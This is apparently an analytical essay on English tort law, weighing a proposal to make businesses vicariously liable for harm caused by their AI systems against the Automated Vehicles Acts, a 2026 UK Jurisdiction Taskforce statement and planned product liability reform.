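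A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone did wrong. In the example, it would compensate all 15 victims of the AI driver, while the human driver's victims would still have to prove negligence. Unless the fund charged dangerous users more, it would do little to make them careful. Its advantage is that victims would avoid litigation, which is a large benefit when most claims are small. A claim under Morgan's proposal would still require an argument about whether the machine drove badly.

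The European Commission's 2022 proposals took a different approach. They mainly aimed to make it easier for victims to prove their case, under both product liability and fault-based liability, according to Kim (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. Morgan says that the product liability reforms "do not address the liability gap". The reforms make it easier to claim against the maker, which is a different claim from the one that the victim has lost.

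### Can a machine be careless?

Vicarious liability requires a tort, and negligence sounds like a mental failing. Huberman answers that courts judge what people do, not what they were thinking. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court can ask whether a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and stopped, without examining the car's software. The law already treats learner drivers in much the same way, disregarding whether they tried their best.

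Huberman accepts that treating the machine as an actor is a legal fiction, but compares it to playing chess against a computer. A player does better by assuming that the computer wants to win than by reading its code, and can make that assumption without believing that the computer wants anything. The argument works well for negligence but would be harder to apply to torts such as deceit, which depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended.

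Ryan Abbott, whose work Huberman discusses, illustrates the idea with a crane. If a human operator misjudges where to drop a steel frame and it lands on a passer-by, liability depends on whether the operator was negligent. If the crane tips over because it is defective, the case falls under product liability. Existing law treats a computer that operates the crane and misjudges the drop like the defective crane. Abbott thinks this case is more like the careless operator, since the computer made the same mistake while doing the operator's job. He would treat the computer as a tortfeasor and make its manufacturer liable.

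Lim and Morgan say that the chapter explores what standard the computer should meet. In the 2025 chapter, Morgan complains that Parliament never considered whether driverless vehicles should meet a "reasonable robot" standard or the standard of a human driver. The human standard fits Morgan's reasoning better, because it gives victims the claim they would have had against an employee.

Abbott uses "reasonable robot" for a more radical proposal. According to Huberman, he would hold people to the machine's standard once machines are safer, to encourage the switch to machines. This would be impartial in one sense, since everyone would face the same test. But Morgan objects elsewhere in the 2025 chapter to holding safety drivers to a standard no human can reach, and the same objection seems to apply here. Raising the standard only for machines would avoid this problem but discourage firms from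 using machines that are as safe as people.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes a statistical test under which an AI would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for all humans and AIs doing the same thing. The test is attractive because the standard would rise as machines improved, and a court would not have to imagine a human in the machine's place. However, if the two drivers in the invented example were typical of all drivers, the AI's accident rate would be exactly average and it would not be negligent. The ten people it injured through bad driving would then recover nothing, while the human driver's ten victims would recover £200,000. For Morgan, that would be a reason to judge each accident separately.

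The human standard also causes difficulty when a machine can do things that people cannot. Suppose the bakery's robot has sensors that detect a child behind a parked van, whom no human driver could have seen, and it fails to stop. The robot has not been careless by human standards. Morgan could reply that there is no liability gap, because the child would have had no claim against a human driver either, and that the family can still sue the maker or the bakery for its own fault. That reply is consistent, but the new claim would then give deployers no reason to make their machines better than people. The claim would also be hard to use for work that no human has done. Ramakrishnan, who prefers to develop negligence liability for companies that build foundation models, lists a "baseline problem" among the difficulties with vicarious liability for AI.

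### Who is the employer?

Suppose the robot's maker updates its software every night and watches it from a control room, while the bakery decides where and when it goes. Burton and colleagues would make the user liable, while Abbott would choose the manufacturer. Jeffrey Gurney, whom Huberman also discusses, would choose the manufacturer too, since he wants the law to treat the makers of automated cars as their drivers.

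Huberman sees a case for holding either the user or the maker liable. The machine works for the user, so the user looks like the employer. But its designers decided how it would tend to behave, and holding makers liable would be a smaller change from existing product liability law. Huberman leaves the choice open as a matter of policy.

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes a test under which a company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The bakery and the maker could both meet this test. That need not defeat Morgan's proposal, because English law already allows two employers to be liable for the same wrong. When the Supreme Court adopted "akin to employment" in 2012, it held a religious institute liable, alongside a school's managers, for abuse by brothers who taught at the school. Morgan could allow the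 same for AI, with the two companies dividing the cost.

Tech-impartiality suggests another test, which is to ask who would have employed the human. If the robot replaces the bakery's own driver, the bakery should be liable. If the bakery used to pay a courier company and now pays a robot delivery company, the robot company should be liable instead of the bakery, because the courier was an independent contractor.

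This works for straightforward replacements but not for all software. A small business that subscribes to an AI accounting service may be replacing a bookkeeper on its staff or an outside accountant, or may never have had either. The subscriber would be liable in the first case but not in the second, even though the software and the terms are the same. A statute would probably need a simpler rule, and the simplest is to make the business that uses the system liable. Victims would then sometimes have a claim they would not have had if the business had hired a contractor.

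Morgan's two axes from 2012, day-to-day control and discretion in role, might help. No published summary of the AI proposal mentions them, so applying them here tests the older theory and is not part of Morgan's case. A robot that the bakery owns is under more day-to-day control than any soldier, since the bakery can decide when it runs and switch it off. That much control should put the robot on the liable side of the chart, even if it has a lot of discretion about how to do its job.

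By contrast, a customer using an AI service that runs on the provider's computers may only be able to set a task and cancel the subscription. That customer is in much the same position as the church whose volunteer cleans the hall after hours. The customer has little control and the AI may have wide discretion, which suggests that the AI is more like an independent contractor. The chart gives a plausible way to separate the two kinds of case, although many services would fall somewhere in between.

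The chart also fits software less well because Morgan's answer to the surgeon objection relied on the employer's right to give orders, and a machine has no duty to obey. The bakery has only the practical ability to make the robot do things, and that ability may fail in exactly the cases that end in court.

Whoever the employer is, the harm must be connected to the job. Huberman would make deployers liable only for the characteristic risks of the task. Suppose a car learns to save energy and starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery, killing someone with carbon monoxide. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving. But a chauffeur who ran the engine to charge the battery would surely be doing the job, only badly. The law needs to separate what employees do at work from what they do for themselves because employees have private lives and grudges, as the Morrisons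 auditor did. A car has neither, so it is hard to see what it could have been doing other than its job.

### Does the analogy hide the people responsible?

Kim objects to talking about machines as if they acted. Kim describes so-called autonomous decision-making as automated model fitting, in which software finds statistical patterns in data that people have supplied. Kim calls the harm "AI-mediated" and sees the real difficulty as the number of people who contributed to it. If lawmakers believe that AI is beyond human control, they may underestimate what people can do to prevent accidents, and courts may fail to find the person whose conduct led to an accident.

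Morgan can accept most of this proposal. The statute would make a human or a company pay without attributing blame to the machine, and the victim could still sue a careless designer. Ayres and Balkin (2024) also describe AI systems as agents, "risky agents without intentions", but conclude that the law must regulate the people and organisations that use them.

Kim's objection is stronger as a point about practice. If victims can win by showing that the robot drove badly, few will pay experts to find out why. The bakery would have a reason to find out, because it might recover its money from the maker. Morgan makes a similar argument about the insurers of driverless cars, who have more expertise than victims and can choose good test cases. However, he admits that insurers face the same legal obstacles as victims would. A small bakery would often have to bear the loss itself.

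Kim's argument also affects the size of the gap. If courts looked harder for human fault, victims in the example might succeed in 8 cases instead of 3, and statutory vicarious liability would add only £40,000 to what they recover. Morgan's best reply is that those 8 victims would still have to bear the cost of proving fault.

Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, supports holding people and companies liable for what their algorithms do, but argues that most available models are not good enough. Diamantis wants a model that produces good outcomes, has a realistic chance of adoption and promotes values such as explainability. Morgan's proposal would produce good outcomes if the aim is to restore lost claims. Its chance of adoption is harder to judge, because it needs an Act of Parliament, though courts would be applying a familiar rule. It does least for explainability, because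 a court that judges only how the machine behaved does not need to know why. Deployers might still want systems that keep good records, at least to defend themselves or to bring claims against the maker.

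## How the proposal compares with the law of 2025 and 2026

Parliament has not passed a statute like the one Morgan proposes, but it has legislated for one kind of machine, the driverless car. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with accidents caused by these cars, and Morgan's 2025 chapter is mainly about how well the Act does this.

### The insurer pays

If a driverless car causes an accident while driving itself, a pedestrian it hits can claim directly from the car's insurer under the 2018 Act, without having to prove that anyone was at fault or that the car was defective. If the car is uninsured, its owner has to pay instead. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property (up to £1.2 million for property), and people riding in the car can claim too.

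Once the insurer has paid, it can sue anyone the victim could have sued, such as the car's maker. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a chapter in the handbook Lim and Morgan edited, Goudkamp suspects that insurers will mostly sue the drivers of other vehicles involved, because those drivers have British insurers who will pay.

As passed in 2018, the Act applies only to vehicles on the Secretary of State's list. The vehicle must also be driving itself, meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. In Morgan's view this leaves out Level 3 cars, which may ask a human to take over. Goudkamp imagines a car that still needs monitoring hitting a pedestrian because of a defect, when the person monitoring it had no chance to prevent the collision. The pedestrian has no claim under the Act and none against the driver, who was not negligent, so there is still a liability gap on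 the roads. The bakery's pavement robot would also be outside the Act unless the Secretary of State had listed it.

When Morgan wrote the chapter, Parliament was considering a Bill to change the listing system. It passed in May 2024 as the Automated Vehicles Act, which replaces the list with an authorisation procedure. The Secretary of State must draw up safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act did not change the insurer's liability without fault. English law therefore uses the human driver as a standard for allowing driverless cars on the road, but not for compensating the people they hit.

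### Better off by luck

Morgan accepts that the 2018 Act spares victims a difficult claim against the maker, but he objects that it breaches tech-impartiality, the principle that tort law should treat equally risky technologies alike. A pedestrian has to prove carelessness if hit by a human driver but not if hit by a driverless car. The Act even seems to let strangers claim for psychiatric injury after seeing a driverless car crash, which they normally cannot do if a human was driving.

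Parliament does not seem to have noticed that it was favouring these victims. Morgan can see why a government might intentionally favour them, since people in San Francisco have deliberately disrupted driverless taxis and the public may need reassuring. The victims are worse off in some ways. They have three years to claim for damaged property instead of the usual six, and when Morgan wrote, the industry fund that pays the victims of uninsured drivers had not agreed to cover uninsured driverless cars.

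The cost falls on the technology. In the earlier example of the delivery firm, the insurer would pay £100,000 more for the AI driver than for a human driver who had just as many accidents, and could recover only £60,000 from anyone else. Morgan calls the Act a "sticking plaster" because it shifts the problem of suing the maker from victims to insurers, for whom it is no easier in law. Insurers do have some power over makers, since they can charge more to cover models that crash more often and refuse to cover cars whose makers withhold crash data. But some insurers will have business ties with makers that they don't want to damage.

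Goudkamp also objects to the unequal treatment, but is more concerned with how arbitrary it is for victims. They don't choose what kind of car hits them, and he sees no reason why their compensation should depend on that rather than, for example, on how badly they are hurt. He thinks Parliament gave too little thought to the alternatives, which included a government compensation fund, making the suppliers of driverless cars arrange the insurance, and first-party insurance, where injured people claim on their own policies. The government had considered first-party insurance for all vehicles but thought it "too disruptive and costly at this stage".

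More generally, Goudkamp dislikes having separate schemes for separate kinds of accident, because they complicate the law and the differences between them are usually arbitrary. That objection also applies to Morgan's proposed statute, although it would create fewer differences than the 2018 Act did because it would copy the rule for human employees. The statute would cover only commercial use, so whether someone injured by a robot mower had a claim could depend on who owned the mower, which is also a matter of luck for the victim.

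To avoid separate liability rules for human and automated driving, Morgan suggests strict liability for human drivers as well. Under the present rules, drivers can be labelled negligent even when their conduct was not really blameworthy. Separate rules would also cause confusion after a hit-and-run, when nobody may know whether a human was driving.

Like the human standard of the 2024 proposal, this idea treats people and machines alike. The two differ in how generous they are to victims, and there is a reason to be more generous on the roads, where compulsory insurance spreads the cost among motorists. Morgan warns against applying the rules of motor cases in areas where defendants may have no insurance. It would be sensible to combine strict liability for all road vehicles with statutory vicarious liability for other commercial uses of AI, although Morgan does not say so explicitly.

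The 2018 Act's rules on careless victims bear on whether courts could apply a human standard to machines. If a pedestrian stepped out carelessly, a court normally reduces the damages by comparing the pedestrian's fault with the driver's. A driverless car cannot be at fault, so under the Act the court treats the car's "behaviour" as fault. The court must then make whatever reduction would apply if the pedestrian had sued someone else, but the Act does not identify this other person. Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment", and suggests that the other person may be an imaginary human who drove just as the car did. Morgan sees a risk of bringing in human standards "via the back door". This would be encouraging for the 2024 proposal, though, because judges would get practice at the comparison it requires.

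### The Taskforce's statement

Most other machines are not covered by a special Act. The fullest recent account of the law that applies to them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The Taskforce is backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement after consulting a group of experts that did not include Morgan but did include Ryan Abbott, who would treat a computer as a tortfeasor. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

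The Taskforce agrees with Morgan that vicarious liability covers an employee's negligent use of AI but not what an AI system does by itself. It took this view in both the draft and the final version because AI has no legal personality.

The Taskforce also accepts that some victims will have no claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports its view that those who develop, deploy or operate AI are generally not liable to people with whom they have no contract, unless they were negligent or meant to do harm. The main exception is for AI built into a defective physical product. Mandagere reports that even a negligence claim against a developer may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the software would go wrong.

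None of this counts for or against Morgan's proposal, because the Taskforce set out to describe the law, not to reform it. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette, "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be."

The Taskforce differs from Morgan on who is likely to pay. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce expects that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. But the Taskforce also admits that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. Under Morgan's statute, the deployer would be liable however autonomous the system was, and victims would not have to wait for the courts to resolve this.

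### The hospital's own duty

Mills & Reeve point out that the final statement has a section on non-delegable duties, which the draft had not mentioned. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS Trust, the body that runs a hospital, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman add that the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

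In the sepsis example in *Mind the Gaps*, the patient had no claim against the hospital if the doctor had reasonably relied on the system's bad advice. If the Taskforce is right, the patient may now have a claim.

How much this helps depends on what counts as a breach. A non-delegable duty is usually a duty to see that care is taken, by whoever does the work. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that an education authority owed such a duty to a pupil injured in a swimming lesson, and so would be liable if the outside contractors supervising it had been careless. On that approach, the Trust is liable if the developer was careless. But the developer, the doctor and the Trust might all take reasonable care, and the tool might still misread a scan that a competent radiologist would have read correctly. Because the tool cannot be careless in law, the patient would then win only if a court treated the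 tool's mistake as a breach in itself.

The lawyers who have commented on the statement do not settle this. Mishcon de Reya take the Taskforce to mean that an organisation with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI, but do not say whether somebody else must have been negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses a clinician who reasonably relies on a wrong AI output. The firm expects the defence to argue that there was no breach of duty, in which case the patient would have to claim against the developer or supplier.

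Even on the generous view, non-delegable duties would not protect many people. An employer has a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, so a baker hit by the robot inside the bakery might have a claim that a pedestrian outside would not. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce also mentions operations on the highway that create dangers for other users. The pedestrian could try to rely on that, but the argument would be weak. If ordinary deliveries counted, a firm that hired an independent courier would be liable for the courier's careless driving, and it generally isn't.

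Morgan also disliked this route in 2012 because it would make a charity more heavily liable for its volunteers than for its staff. Similarly, if courts held a hospital responsible for every wrong output from its software, including those a careful doctor might have produced, the hospital could be more heavily liable for its software than for its doctors.

### Is the gap only theoretical?

At the launch, Lavy said the consultation had raised questions about "liability gaps". One was that AI can cause harm even when deploying it was reasonable, and he noted that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not apply to pure software. Another was the difficulty of proving causation. He added that the gap was more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to deal with hard cases of causation, such as claims for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

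According to the Law Gazette, that remark was about causation, so it would not answer Morgan, whose hardest cases are those in which nobody was careless. In the mesothelioma cases, employers had wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, but nobody could tell which exposure had caused the cancer. The courts let the workers win by proving that a breach of duty had materially increased the risk. That rule helps a victim who can show that somebody was careless but not that the carelessness caused the injury.

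Lavy also said that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". Morgan would agree, and wants to make that user liable. Under present law, the user is liable in negligence only if the decision to deploy the system, or the way it was used, was careless.

The misread scan would be a good test case if the court found that everyone involved had taken reasonable care. If the patient won, Morgan's gap would be mostly closed in NHS hospitals. A similar claim by a pedestrian against the bakery would test the rest of the argument, because the bakery probably owes the pedestrian no non-delegable duty. If the pedestrian lost even though a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, the case would show that the gap exists.

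Morgan also argues that people with small claims are worse off. Test cases could not show whether this is true, because those people may never sue. The evidence would have to come from what insurers and deployers pay to settle ordinary claims. So far, few AI cases of any size have reached the English courts.

### Reforming product liability

The law is more likely to change soon for those who make AI than for those who use it. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists its provisional proposals, several of which deal with problems that Morgan had identified:

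- AI systems and other software would count as products, even if the maker supplies them by download.
- The law would be clearer about who is liable when someone has substantially modified a product after supply.
- Where the evidence is exceptionally difficult, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products, so a maker could probably still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

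The European Union is further ahead than the UK. Its new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* The directive does not change the UK's 1987 Act. The EU has dropped the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal on fault-based claims.

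Morgan called for this kind of reform in the 2025 chapter. It would help insurers recover from the makers of driverless cars and, if his own proposal became law, would help deployers in the same way. But it would not fully close the liability gap, because the victim would still have to show that the product was defective, if necessary with the help of the presumption. A robot that is safe overall may make one bad mistake that would be negligent in a human, and it is unclear whether that makes the robot defective. Mindy Duffourc explains why in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Courts are used to assessing a product's fixed condition, but AI products have "behavior", and the law sets standards of behaviour only for persons.

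Some losses would also remain outside the 1987 Act. If the robot smashed a shop window, the shop could not claim under the Act, because it covers damage to private property only. The Commission would extend it to property with both private and business uses, but a shop window would not normally qualify. The bakery would have been vicariously liable if a human driver had carelessly broken the window.

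In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those who are. Morgan's statute would make the deployer pay first. To meet the committee's concern, it would need to stop developers from using their contracts to block a deployer's claim for a contribution.

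No court or law reform body appears to have taken up Morgan's proposal, and Morgan does not appear to have responded in print to the Taskforce's statement. The Law Commission (2025) has come closest, saying in its discussion paper on AI that a future project might consider civil or criminal liability for the "acts or omissions of AI".
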